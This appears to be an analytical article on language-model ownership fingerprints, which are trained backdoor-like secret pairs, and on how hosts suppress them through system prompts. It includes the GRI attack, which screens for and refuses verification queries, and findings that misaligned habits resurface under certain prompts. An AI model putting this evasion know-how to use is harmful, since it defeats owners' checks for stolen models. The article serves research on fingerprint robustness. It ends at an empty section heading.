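# Suppressing language model fingerprints by changing the system prompt

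## How a language model is marked and how the owner checks for the mark

A language model fingerprint is a behaviour, found in a model or trained into it, that lets the model's owner recognise copies. Owners want one because a large language model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, are expensive to produce but easy to copy. Training Meta's original LLaMA took 23 days on 2,048 processors, according to *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024). Anyone who obtains the weights can train them a little further, rename the model and release it publicly as their own work.

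Owners lose control of a model mainly when the file leaks or when someone ignores the licence they published it under (Xu, Yue and colleagues, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, 2025). A leak came to light in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b. The head of the French company Mistral blamed an employee of one of its early customers, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*.

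### The Llama3-V dispute

The best-documented case of a published model appearing under another name is Llama3-V, a model for images and text. Two Stanford undergraduates and a third researcher released it in late May 2024, according to Peng, in *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. Within days, pzc163, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, accused the developers of theft in a discussion thread there. The code and configuration matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from the Chinese group OpenBMB, apart from renamed variables.

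OpenBMB investigated and posted its findings in the same thread. Llama3-V ran on OpenBMB's code once its parameters were renamed. A more striking test used a skill that OpenBMB had never announced. It had trained its model to read Tsinghua bamboo characters, a rare script from China's Warring States period, on scans that it had not released. On about 1,000 images of these characters, Llama3-V and the OpenBMB model gave exactly the same answer 87% of the time, while no other pair of models in the comparison agreed on any image. Llama3-V got 236 images wrong and the OpenBMB model got 194 wrong, with 182 errors common to both. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reported that two of Llama3-V's developers apologised and said they would withdraw the model.

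OpenBMB was lucky that the bamboo characters worked as a fingerprint, although nobody had planned them as one, and that anyone could download the suspect model's weights. An owner who wants comparable evidence in a future dispute has to plant a secret before release and prepare for a suspect model that is available only as a web service.

### Training in a secret question and answer

Owners usually mark a language model with a query-response fingerprint. The owner chooses secret inputs, called fingerprint queries, assigns each a fixed output, called the fingerprint response, and trains the model until it has memorised the pairs. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) proposes a different design, but describes such private pairs as the basis of most fingerprints that an owner can check from outside. The method comes from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds poisoned examples to the training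 data so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, call their scheme a benign form of backdoor.

Instructional Fingerprinting is the method that later work most often attacks or compares itself with. Each query contains a string of gibberish, which the owner draws at random from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary entries in the model's vocabulary. In the version meant for checks through a public interface, the query also includes an instruction to decrypt the string and a hint that it is a fingerprint message. The response is always the same short sentence, ending in the Japanese word for hedgehog. The owner needs only ten pairs of queries and responses, and trains the model on them together with fifty ordinary instructions and answers,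 which keep it from producing nonsense. Training takes less than a minute on one processor for a model with 13 billion parameters.

A small change to the training objective helps the mark survive later fine-tuning. Write q for the query and r for the response. The first version of the method trained the model on the whole text, that is, on p(q, r) = p(q) · p(r | q), so the model also had to learn to predict the gibberish in the query. The improved version trains on p(r | q) alone. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* gives a plausible reason why this lasts longer: fragments of the query may appear in a later user's training data, but the complete string almost never will, so training on that data does little to weaken the link from q to r. With the first version, ten of the eleven test models still gave between 32% and 44% of the responses after users had fine-tuned them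 on other data. With the new objective and the more natural "decrypt" wording, eleven of twelve user models gave every response and the twelfth gave 75%.

In the training examples, the decrypt request follows a stock system prompt, adapted from the chat model Vicuna, about a curious user and a helpful, polite assistant. The model therefore learns to give its secret answer after one particular system prompt.

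The owner also chooses which weights to change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, alongside a weight matrix W. The model then computes with W + BA. In the Instructional Fingerprinting experiments, LoRA lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, less than full fine-tuning did, but later training erased the fingerprint more easily.

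A fingerprint embedded with LoRA can also be incomplete before any attack. In *ImF*, which introduces the Implicit Fingerprint, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) embedded ten Instructional Fingerprinting pairs in fifteen models, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. After full fine-tuning, all fifteen models returned all ten responses. After LoRA, the weakest returned three. In *Construction-Driven Injection*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar shortfall for LoRA, 49% of 132 pairs, but this figure may be unreliable because their results list the same LoRA figures for two quite different models. Any figure for how much of a LoRA fingerprint an attack removed should therefore be reported with the share of responses the model returned before the attack.

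Text watermarking is a related technique that slightly biases a model's word choices so that a statistical test can later detect whether a passage came from a machine, whereas fingerprinting lets owners check whether a model descends from theirs. The terms are unsettled, and Xu and colleagues note that many methods now called fingerprinting used to be called model watermarking. The techniques also overlap, since a statistical fingerprint uses a watermark's bias in word choice to mark the model itself.

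### What the model reads, and who writes it

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models work with. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes how software builds this sequence from a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant", and adds special markers to show where each message begins. The system prompt, which tells the model how to behave, usually comes first, followed by the user's message. The model then writes its answer one token at a time and reads back what it has written so far. Roles are a convention that the model learned in training, since all language models "operate on linear sequences of tokens", as Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* puts it.

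In symbols, let s be the system prompt, u the user's message and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on the tokens of the answer. The probability of an answer is

p(y | s, u) = p(y₁ | s, u) · p(y₂ | s, u, y₁) · p(y₃ | s, u, y₁, y₂) · …

and the weights determine every factor. The system prompt stands behind the bar in each one.

The host, who runs the suspect model, writes s. It can also adjust how the software picks tokens, filter the answer before sending it on, and change the weights if it holds them. The verifier, who is the owner or someone acting for the owner, writes only u and sees only the answer. The verifier cannot set s by labelling a message as a system prompt, because the application assigns roles outside the message text, as OpenAI (2024) describes for its own models. So the owner trained the model to make p(r | s₀, q) high for some opening text s₀, but the check measures p(r | s, q) for an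 s that the host chose and need not disclose.

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) defines an explicit threat model for this arrangement. The host holds the weights, can experiment on them offline and knows how the fingerprinting method works, but does not know the secret pairs. It also has no second model of equal quality that could answer instead, since a host with such a model would have little reason to steal. The verifier has access only to the public interface. Russinovich and colleagues add that queries cost money and that the host can limit how many it accepts.

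Designers of fingerprints assume different opponents. In a July 2026 paper, Cui and colleagues defend against a host that may fine-tune the model, store its weights at lower precision, prune some of them or block strange-looking inputs. They do not list changing the system prompt.

Some hosts do not hold the model's weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without saying where the answers come from, and found that 187 research papers had used them. Of the 24 endpoints tested, 11 failed a fingerprint check of whether the model behind the service was the advertised one. That check compares a model's natural style of answering with reference models and involves no planted secret, so the result is weak evidence about how trained fingerprints fare with resellers. A reseller without the weights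 cannot fine-tune the model, but it can put its own system prompt in front of every message it forwards.

### Suppression and erasure

A fingerprint check can fail on a real copy of the model for two reasons. In suppression, the host leaves the weights unchanged but changes something around them, such as the system prompt s. The model would still give the fingerprint response with the original system prompt s₀, so p(r | s₀, q) remains high, but p(r | s, q) has dropped. In erasure, the host changes the weights until p(r | s₀, q) is low as well. Xu and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between inference-time removal and training-time removal.

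Publications often blur the difference. Wu and colleagues describe their system-prompt attack as "effectively erasing" fingerprints, but they also point out that the attack's instructions do not alter the weights, so by the definitions above it suppresses the fingerprints.

A suppressed fingerprint comes back at once if the host restores the old system prompt or drops the new one by mistake during an update, because the new prompt left the fingerprint intact. After a thorough erasure, no system prompt brings the response back.

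The owner may also obtain the host's copy of the weights, through a court order or another leak. If the host changed only the system prompt, the weights are identical to the owner's, and a direct comparison shows this without any secret query. The owner can also run the weights with the original system prompt and check for the fingerprint response. Identification is harder if the host erased the fingerprint by further training, because that changes the weights. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* tests the simple approach of measuring how far a suspect model's weights are from those of LLaMA2 7B. Three unrelated models of the same design were at distances of 115 to 145. Eleven known descendants of LLaMA2 ranged from under 1 to 189, so at least one descendant was farther away than all three unrelated models. More refined methods for comparing weights exist, and Gloaguen,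 Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, consider them robust, but they point out that a host offering a model through a web interface seldom gives anyone the weights.

Suppression therefore leaves the fingerprint intact but keeps the owner from detecting it without inspecting the host's servers. That may be enough for a host that never expects to allow such an inspection.

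### Two success rates that share a name

Researchers report the outcome of these contests in two figures. The fingerprint success rate, or FSR, is in its original form a share of queries:

FSR = (fingerprint queries that draw the expected response) / (fingerprint queries sent)

Whether an answer counts as "expected" depends on how strictly the owner compares it with the fingerprint response. For instance, the owner may require the answer to begin with that response or accept it anywhere in the answer. The attack success rate (ASR) measures the host's success. Nasery and colleagues define it as the share of fingerprint queries that fail to verify under an attack. If both rates count single queries and use the same comparison, ASR = 1 − FSR. In research on data poisoning, "attack success rate" instead means the share of triggers that work, which corresponds to the FSR.

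FSR also has two meanings, so very different scores in two papers can describe almost the same behaviour. Wu and colleagues measure the share of queries that draw the secret answer. They send ten queries, so each success adds ten percentage points. Gloaguen and colleagues run the whole detection check five times and measure the share of runs that identify the model. For Instructional Fingerprinting, each run sends eight queries and counts as a success if at least one draws the right response. If a system prompt blocked seven of the eight answers in every run, the FSR would be 100% by their method but 12.5% if one counted queries.

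## How a changed system prompt stops a trained response

Training makes the fingerprint response r likely after the query q and the training system prompt s₀. It does not guarantee that r stays likely if the host replaces s₀ with another system prompt s.

### What training raises and what it leaves open

The gap is visible in the training objective. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, fine-tune a model to minimise the loss

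−log p(r | q)

summed over all fingerprint pairs. The loss for a pair approaches zero as the probability of its response approaches 1. If every training example opens with the same system prompt, the model in fact learns to minimise −log p(r | s₀, q), and no other system prompt enters the sum. What happens under other prompts depends on how far the learned link between query and response generalises, and the owner has to find that out by testing.

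Since the weights stay as they were, a new system prompt can act only through what the model computes from its input. In the standard description that Xu and colleagues give, the model turns everything it has read so far into a list of numbers h, called the hidden state, and then computes

p(next token) = softmax(Wh + b)

where W and b are fixed weights. The expression Wh + b gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. A different system prompt produces a different h and therefore different scores. And because the probabilities must add up to 1, a token can lose probability simply because the score of another token rose.

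An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the fingerprint response begins with "Based", as it does in Instructional Fingerprinting, and the first token can be only one of three. The host replaces the training prompt with an instruction to talk like a pirate.

| First token (all numbers invented) | Score under s₀ | Probability under s₀ | Score under pirate prompt | Probability under pirate prompt |
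|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Based" (starts the fingerprint response) | 6 | 98.2% | 6 | 11.9% |
| "I" (starts an ordinary answer) | 2 | 1.8% | 2 | 0.2% |
| "Ahoy" | −2 | under 0.1% | 8 | 87.9% |

The score of "Based" is still 6, the value training gave it, but its probability has dropped from 98% to 12% because "Ahoy" now scores higher. If the host's software always picks the most probable token, the fingerprint response never starts. If the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, about one answer in eight still begins with "Based". An owner who sends eight such queries has a 64% chance of seeing at least one answer that begins this way, provided the answers are independent.

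The first token does not determine the rest of the reply. The model was trained to write "on my fingerprint" after "Based", but it was not trained on what should follow "Ahoy". It may write a pirate greeting and then the secret sentence, or continue with something unrelated.

An owner who has the weights can measure the effect of a prompt without waiting for a response to disappear. *Language Model Maps* uses the term "prompt shift" for the movement of a model's output probabilities when the prompt changes; *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026), to give it its full title, measures the shift as a difference between log-likelihoods. Applied to a fingerprint, that gives

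Δ = log p(r | s, q) − log p(r | s₀, q)

For the first token in the example, Δ is about −2.1 (natural logarithm). A value near zero means that the new prompt has barely changed how likely the response is. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses a similar measure for other trained habits. It takes the difference between how often a habit appears under a given prompt and under a neutral one, then subtracts the same difference for the model before training, because some prompts would bring out the habit in any model. For a fingerprint, this correction should be tiny, since a model without the fingerprint almost never gives the response.

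### Evidence that trained behaviour depends on the system prompt

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues tested this directly on fingerprints. Their method, Scalable Fingerprinting, trains the model to answer natural-looking questions with sensible but uncommon responses, such as "Deutsch" instead of "German" for the official language of Germany. By default the response is a single token, and a fingerprint counts as present if that token is the model's most probable one. They then placed each query inside a "prompt wrapper", which could be a system prompt or some other added instruction. The share of fingerprints they detected fell from 99.2% to 55.1% in a model with 1,024 fingerprints, and from 99.3% to 54.2% in one with 4,096.

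Nasery, Hayase and colleagues also trained versions of the model with a set of system prompts in the fingerprint examples. Detection inside the wrapper then rose to 98.5% and 98.6%, which is good evidence that the first models had learned many of the responses only for the bare query. They do not report whether the test wrapper was among the training prompts, so the recovery may not extend to wording that was not used in training.

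Other trained habits can also depend on the system prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. They then repeated the training with a system prompt in every example telling the model that it always speaks Spanish. Without that prompt, the new model almost never answered general questions in Spanish, though it still often used capitals. The answers in the two training sets were identical, so adding the prompt had made the Spanish habit depend on it.

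One of their experiments closely resembles fingerprinting. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a special string in the user's message, and 6,000 examples of secure code without the string. After training, the string also triggered misaligned answers. When the training examples included a system prompt that described bad behaviour in response to an unusual token, the string had far less effect under neutral system prompts. Training with system prompts that did not mention any trigger reduced the effect much less.

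That last finding limits the comparison with fingerprints. The stock system prompt in the Instructional Fingerprinting data describes a polite assistant and mentions no secret, so by this evidence the response should depend on it only weakly. Leaving out s₀ may therefore weaken the response very little. To stop the response, the new prompt would have to steer the model toward a different answer, as the pirate instruction does in the invented example.

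A habit that has disappeared under one system prompt may only be suppressed, not erased from the weights. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4.1 model that had learned to give misaligned answers and was then trained on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. After this training, the model gave no misaligned answers in the standard test, but gave many under a system prompt about coding. Tan and colleagues also found that some system prompts could bring back habits their method had apparently prevented.

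### Eight system prompts on three models

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the most informative comparison of fingerprints under ordinary system prompts. It served as a baseline for their own statistical method, which reached an FSR of 1.0 throughout. They used Instructional Fingerprinting and Scalable Fingerprinting to fingerprint three instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B). Both methods were designed for models that simply continue a text, so the team first adapted them to the chat format.

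FSR is again the share of five detection runs that succeed. An Instructional Fingerprinting run succeeds if at least one of eight replies is an exact match. A Scalable Fingerprinting run sends 1,024 queries and needs about 401 exact matches (39%), a threshold that limits false alarms to one in a thousand. With no special system prompt, both methods had an FSR of 1.0 on all three models at every sampling temperature tested.

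Four of the system prompts were short and looked harmless. Two were leaked prompts for GPT-5's "Robot" and default personalities, from which the team had removed the parts about tools. The last two were adversarial, though each was only one short sentence.

| What the system prompt asks | Instructional, Llama-3.2-1B | Instructional, Qwen2.5-3B | Instructional, Llama-3.1-8B | Scalable, Llama-3.2-1B | Scalable, Qwen2.5-3B | Scalable, Llama-3.1-8B |
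|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the question first | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reason before answering | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Advertise a company name first | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer only in English | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 "Robot" personality | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 default personality | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
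| Talk like a pirate | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Answer only questions about weather | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Instructional Fingerprinting scored zero on every model under both the pirate and weather instructions. Each zero means that none of forty replies, eight in each of five runs, matched the secret sentence. A score of 1.0 is much weaker evidence that the fingerprint survived, since five matching replies out of forty can produce it.

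With the advertising instruction, the three models scored 0.0, 0.2 and 1.0. The score rose with model size, but three models from two families are too few to show that larger models retain fingerprints better.

### What becomes of the response

An FSR of 0.0 does not show what the model wrote instead. The fingerprint response may be absent from the reply, in which case no comparison of the two texts will find it. It may come after other text, where an owner who searches the whole reply would still find it. Or the model may have reworded it, in which case an exact comparison fails but a telltale word may survive. Gloaguen and colleagues do not print the replies they received under these system prompts, so readers can only infer the outcome from the instructions, except where another experiment helps.

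An instruction to begin with certain words mainly pushes the trained response later in the reply. If a model first praises the host's company and then gives the secret sentence, the fingerprint is still there, but a verifier who checks only the beginning of the reply will miss it. Position cannot be the whole explanation, because the instruction to acknowledge the question also asks for opening words, and Instructional Fingerprinting still scored 1.0 under it on all three models. Perhaps the models omitted the acknowledgement when given a fingerprint query but were less likely to omit the advertisement.

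A separate test by Gloaguen and colleagues helps isolate the effect of opening words. They began each reply with a stock English sentence announcing a detailed answer and let the model continue from there. The host adds this sentence outside the system prompt, but as with a changed system prompt, the model has to write its response after text that was not in its training examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, Instructional Fingerprinting still scored 1.0, so the model could produce the secret sentence after an unfamiliar opening. On Qwen2.5-3B the score fell to 0.4, so there the opening seems to have changed what the model wrote next, not just delayed the secret sentence.

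A new style or language can reword the response or remove it, and the published scores are consistent with both. A model that talks like a pirate might still announce the decrypted message in pirate English, with the Japanese word for hedgehog at the end. A search for that word alone would catch this, but an exact comparison with the full sentence would not. The model might instead greet the user as a pirate and never mention the message.

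The English-only instruction tests this explanation, because obeying it would mean translating the Japanese word. Instructional Fingerprinting still scored 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0 under that instruction. At least some replies in nearly every run kept the Japanese, even though the instruction was explicit and emphatic. A contradiction between the system prompt and the secret response is therefore not enough to stop the response. The pirate prompt must have done something more, most likely by changing the answer from its first word. Russinovich and colleagues also include a pirate style among the prompts they use to test their fingerprints, along with a courteous manner, a fixed opening sentence and a named persona.

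Restricting the model to one subject should remove the response altogether. A model that follows the weather-only instruction will refuse a request to decrypt gibberish, and its refusal will not contain any of the secret. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) describe the same obstacle for fingerprints that are not trained into the model. A medical assistant, for example, may refuse questions about code. They also warn that a system prompt much longer than the user's question can dominate the reply.

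They solve this by asking questions from the service's own field. This works because they compare a model's natural way of answering with that of known models, so they can write new questions for each service. An owner with a fixed list of secret queries cannot write new ones after release. For the host, the restriction is practical only if the service has a narrow purpose, since the model will also refuse other users' unrelated questions.

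If the system prompt tells the model to reason first, the model writes some reasoning, z, between the query and the answer. The probability of the trained response then depends on z too, so it becomes p(r | s, q, z) instead of p(r | s, q). If the model treats the query as an ordinary question in its reasoning, an ordinary answer becomes more likely. But the model may also reason for a few lines and then give the memorised response, which then just appears later in the output.

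Gloaguen and colleagues tried a simple reasoning instruction, which did not stop Instructional Fingerprinting on any of the models. A stronger version can remove the response. Wu and colleagues give an example from their GRI attack, which adds a screening instruction and a reasoning instruction. In that example, the model gave an ordinary answer suited to the question instead of a fingerprint response from Chain & Hash, the scheme of Russinovich and colleagues. Reasoning alone is therefore not a reliable way to suppress a fingerprint, and the exact instruction matters.

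### The uneven results of Scalable Fingerprinting

Scalable Fingerprinting scored 0.0 in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and prompt, compared with 7 for Instructional Fingerprinting. However, the two methods have very different detection rules. A Scalable Fingerprinting run with 400 matches out of 1,024 counts as a complete failure, so the larger number of zeros does not show that its individual responses are more fragile.

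Even so, the zeros are lower than the method's inventors would have predicted. About 55% of responses survived their wrapper test, comfortably above the 39% threshold. The length of the responses may explain much of the difference. Gloaguen and colleagues trained the models on long replies, not single tokens; their printed example is a paragraph about the United Nations and its land in New York. A changed phrase anywhere in a paragraph spoils an exact match, and an instruction to acknowledge the question first could spoil hundreds of matches at once. This remains an inference, because they did not repeat the test with one-token responses or a looser comparison. They attribute the fingerprints' brittleness to memorised pairs and exact matching, but do not separate these two possible causes.

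The results for Llama-3.1-8B are hard to explain. Scalable Fingerprinting scored 0.0 under all four short, harmless-looking prompts, but 1.0 under both GPT-5 prompts, 0.8 under the pirate instruction and 1.0 under the weather restriction. The pattern was nearly reversed on Llama-3.2-1B, where the method mostly survived the harmless-looking prompts and failed under the other four. Taken literally, these scores mean that the larger model lost its fingerprint when told to acknowledge a question, but still gave at least 401 memorised answers to general questions in every run when told to discuss only the weather.

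The harmless prompts appear in the main results and the other four in an appendix, and a difference between the two sets of experiments might explain the reversal. For example, the team may have used separately trained copies or swapped some entries for the two Llama models. If the two models' appendix scores for these four prompts were exchanged, Scalable Fingerprinting would hold on the small Llama under most prompts and fail on the large one under all of them. That pattern would be more orderly, but nothing in the paper confirms that entries were swapped.

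Under the adversarial prompts, ten of the twelve scores for the two older methods are zero, and Gloaguen and colleagues comment that these methods "almost systematically fail". That description fits Instructional Fingerprinting but not Scalable Fingerprinting on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model they tested. The two nonzero scores are the only adversarial results for Scalable Fingerprinting on that model, and there the method detected the model in nine runs out of ten. Until someone repeats these runs and publishes the replies, the two scores are weak evidence for either the method's robustness or its fragility on that model.

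### Why the same prompt affects models differently

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, compared the hidden states of 17 models with and without each of 20 system prompts. They measured the share of layers in which the two sets of hidden states differed by more than a fixed threshold. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona changed 50% of layers on average, and prompts that prescribed a format changed 45%. Prompts that restricted the model to one subject changed 26%, with wide variation between models. Safety instructions changed only 7%, which was not statistically different from the effect of minimal prompts such as a plain greeting to a helpful assistant.

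The length of the prompt did not explain this order. Within the persona group, the Shakespearean actor prompt changed more layers than the kindergarten teacher prompt (61% against 36%), which suggests that the effect grows as the requested style moves further from the model's usual one. The changes also influenced the output. In 16 of the 17 models, the output changed more when Usama and Chang replaced the hidden states of the most affected layers with those from a run without the system prompt than when they did the same to the least affected layers.

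They did not test fingerprints, but the pirate result fits their ranking. Telling a chat model to talk like a pirate gives it a persona far from its normal manner, and this stopped Instructional Fingerprinting in every case. The weather restriction was just as effective, although restrictions of its kind changed only about half as many layers. So the number of layers a prompt changes is an imperfect guide to whether it will stop a particular response.

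The share of layers that system prompts change is a poor guide to which models lose their fingerprints. System prompts changed 14% of layers in Qwen2.5-3B and 36% in Llama-3.2-3B, a similar-sized relative of the Llama models in the fingerprint tests. Yet Scalable Fingerprinting failed on Qwen2.5-3B under all eight prompts, and Instructional Fingerprinting scored below 1.0 under six, compared with three on Llama-3.2-1B and two on Llama-3.1-8B.

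A changed system prompt can probably stop a trained response because it only has to make some other token more probable at the start of the reply. A small change in the last layers can do that while leaving most of the computation as it was. Usama and Chang found that a simple classifier could identify the category of prompt from the hidden states at every layer, with 98% accuracy on average, even where the prompt had barely changed the overall structure of those states. Information about the prompt is therefore still available when the model scores its next token. Repeating the replacement experiment on a fingerprinted model would test this explanation by showing which layers bring the secret response back.

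These differences between models matter to owners because hosts write system prompts for many reasons besides evasion. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked and reconstructed system prompts, found that most of their text specifies how the service should operate, and much less of it covers values or refusals. The two GPT-5 prompts in the fingerprint tests came from an ordinary product, yet the "Robot" prompt cut Instructional Fingerprinting to 0.2 on Qwen2.5-3B. A host could therefore suppress a fingerprint by accident, just by giving its assistant a personality. The owner would see the same failed check if the host had suppressed the fingerprint on purpose or was running a different model.

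## The Generation Revision Intervention attack and what it removed

A host can write instructions specifically to suppress a fingerprint, rather than relying on a persona or a restriction to one subject to do so by chance. Wu and colleagues published such an attack in 2025 and named it Generation Revision Intervention (GRI). The host adds two instructions to the system prompt and doesn't need to know the secret pairs. In the published tests, the attack stopped every Instructional Fingerprinting response on every model. Its effect on other fingerprints depended mostly on how the owner had trained them into the model.

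### Two instructions in one system prompt

Under the screening instruction, the model must check each incoming message for signs of a fingerprint query, such as special keywords or odd patterns. If it finds any, it must refuse or give a stock reply. Wu and colleagues compare this step to the safety checks that make chat models refuse dangerous requests.

The reasoning instruction applies to messages that pass the screening. Under this instruction, the model should write out its reasoning step by step, known as a chain of thought, to reach an answer that is factually correct, coherent and suited to the question.

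The idea behind GRI comes from post-generation revision, in which a system checks a finished draft for invented facts, errors or harmful content and then corrects it. A fingerprint response resembles the errors that such a system corrects, since it seldom follows from the question. GRI instead gives the model its instructions before it writes the first token, and the model does everything in one pass, without a finished draft to revise.

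The attack therefore takes little effort, since the host only adds text, but nothing forces the model to obey that text. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe the two stages almost as pieces of software that block or redirect the output. Their diagram shows a general system instruction that stays in place above the additions, so the attack does not rely on removing the prompt that the owner used in training.

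A simple formula separates the two ways in which a fingerprint can fail. Let d be the probability that the model flags the query and withholds its normal answer, and let k be the probability that the fingerprint response still appears when the model does not flag the query. Then

p(response appears) = (1 − d) · k

Suspicious-looking queries fail because d is high, while ordinary-looking ones can fail only if the reasoning instruction makes k low.

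### One conspicuous query and one ordinary question

An Instructional Fingerprinting query contains gibberish for the model to decrypt and an explicit hint that it is a fingerprint message. In Wu and colleagues' example, the model detects the hint and outputs a stock sentence saying that it is a good model, instead of the secret sentence about the hedgehog. The reasoning instruction plays no part in this response.

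The stock reply is odd because a model without a fingerprint would more likely guess at the message or admit that it cannot read it. An owner who received the same compliment in reply to every query might suspect screening, but the compliment would not show whose model it was.

Chain & Hash uses ordinary questions and selects a short answer to each from a prepared list, using a hash function, which turns any data into a scrambled number of fixed length. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists ten such pairs from its own experiments. In one pair, the question asks for the model's favourite cloud shape, and the expected reply is "The answer is Iris".

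Nothing in that question would trigger a screening instruction, so d is close to zero and the outcome depends on k. A model reasoning about clouds has good reason to name a type of cloud rather than a flower. In the Chain & Hash example from Wu and colleagues, the query passed the screening and the model gave an ordinary, fitting answer. Across their wider results, this happened often with one way of training the fingerprint and almost never with the other.

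### Results on fifteen models

Wu and colleagues tested 15 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral 7B and members of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. Eight were base models, trained only to continue text, and seven had been further trained to follow instructions. For each fingerprinting method, they trained every model on ten secret pairs, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning.

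FSR here counts single queries, not detection runs. The means below average the scores of the 15 models, which makes 150 queries per row.

| Fingerprint | Training | Mean FSR without the attack | Mean FSR under GRI | Responses lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | LoRA | 82.0% | 0% | 123 of 123 |
| Chain & Hash | LoRA | 57.3% | 24.7% | 49 of 86 |
| Implicit Fingerprint | LoRA | 91.3% | 76.0% | 23 of 137 |
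| Instructional Fingerprinting | Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0% | 150 of 150 |
| Chain & Hash | Full fine-tuning | 99.3% | 98.7% | 1 of 149 |
| Implicit Fingerprint | Full fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 0 of 150 |

Wu and colleagues' conclusion that current methods "hardly resist" the attack is true of Instructional Fingerprinting but not of Chain & Hash with full fine-tuning, which lost only one response, on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B.

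They also overstate the attack's effect in the LoRA results. They write that both older methods dropped to zero or nearly zero across models, and name Mistral 7B as one of the examples, but that model still gave all ten Chain & Hash responses under attack. Eight of the 15 models gave at least two, and the chat version of Llama 2 gave five.

These details matter because the same paper proposes both the attack and a fingerprint meant to withstand it. With full fine-tuning, GRI affects Implicit Fingerprint and Chain & Hash almost equally. Implicit Fingerprint, whose answers fit their questions, does clearly better only with LoRA, where it lost 17% of its working responses and Chain & Hash lost 57%.

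Wu and colleagues also suggest that larger models partly resist the attack. The LoRA results for Chain & Hash are consistent with this, since the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters kept 12 of 46 responses and the seven larger ones kept 25 of 40. However, Mistral 7B accounted for ten of those 25, and the other six larger models kept half of theirs.

The published figures cannot show whether instruction-tuned models lose more responses than base models, as one might expect given that they should follow the attack's instructions better. Two tables give conflicting scores for Implicit Fingerprint with LoRA. In the main results, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B scored 20% under attack and the base Llama-3.2-3B scored 100%, but a later table swaps the two scores. The overall mean is the same either way. However, using the main results, instruction-tuned models lost 26% of their responses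 and base models lost 9%, while using the later table, they lost 13% and 20% respectively.

### Why the training method mattered so much

The most likely explanation is that full fine-tuning made the fingerprint responses far more probable than any alternative, and LoRA did not. An FSR measured before the attack does not show this difference, because it measures only whether the response appeared. A response that is only slightly more probable than an ordinary answer counts as much as one that is almost certain.

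The LoRA results for Chain & Hash fit this explanation. Four models returned all ten answers before the attack, and under GRI they returned ten, five, four and two. Their perfect scores before the attack therefore did not predict how many answers they would lose. Wu and colleagues did not report the response probabilities, which would have tested the explanation directly.

The LoRA figures also mean less in practice because the attack did well against Chain & Hash where the fingerprint was already weak. An owner who checked a model before release and got back only 57% of the answers would probably train it again.

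The version of Chain & Hash in these tests may have been weaker than necessary. Wu and colleagues note that no public implementation was available, so they presumably wrote their own. They describe its ordinary questions and hash-selected answers, but do not mention training it under several system prompts. Such training greatly helped Scalable Fingerprinting, so the LoRA result is weak evidence about a Chain & Hash fingerprint whose owner has trained it that way.

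The team also did not test the two instructions separately or compare them with a neutral system prompt of the same length. The pirate persona alone had brought Instructional Fingerprinting to zero in other experiments, so a zero under GRI does not by itself prove that the model recognised the query as a fingerprint check.

The effect on ordinary users is also unknown. Wu and colleagues state that the attack leaves legitimate functions intact, but they ran their utility benchmarks (TruthfulQA, WinoGrande and HellaSwag) only before and after embedding the fingerprints, not under the attack prompt. The screening instruction could lead a model to refuse harmless questions about codes or fingerprints, and the reasoning instruction could change answers or make them longer. General-knowledge benchmarks would probably miss the refusals because few of their questions resemble a fingerprint query.

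### The 2026 retest and the role of telltale words

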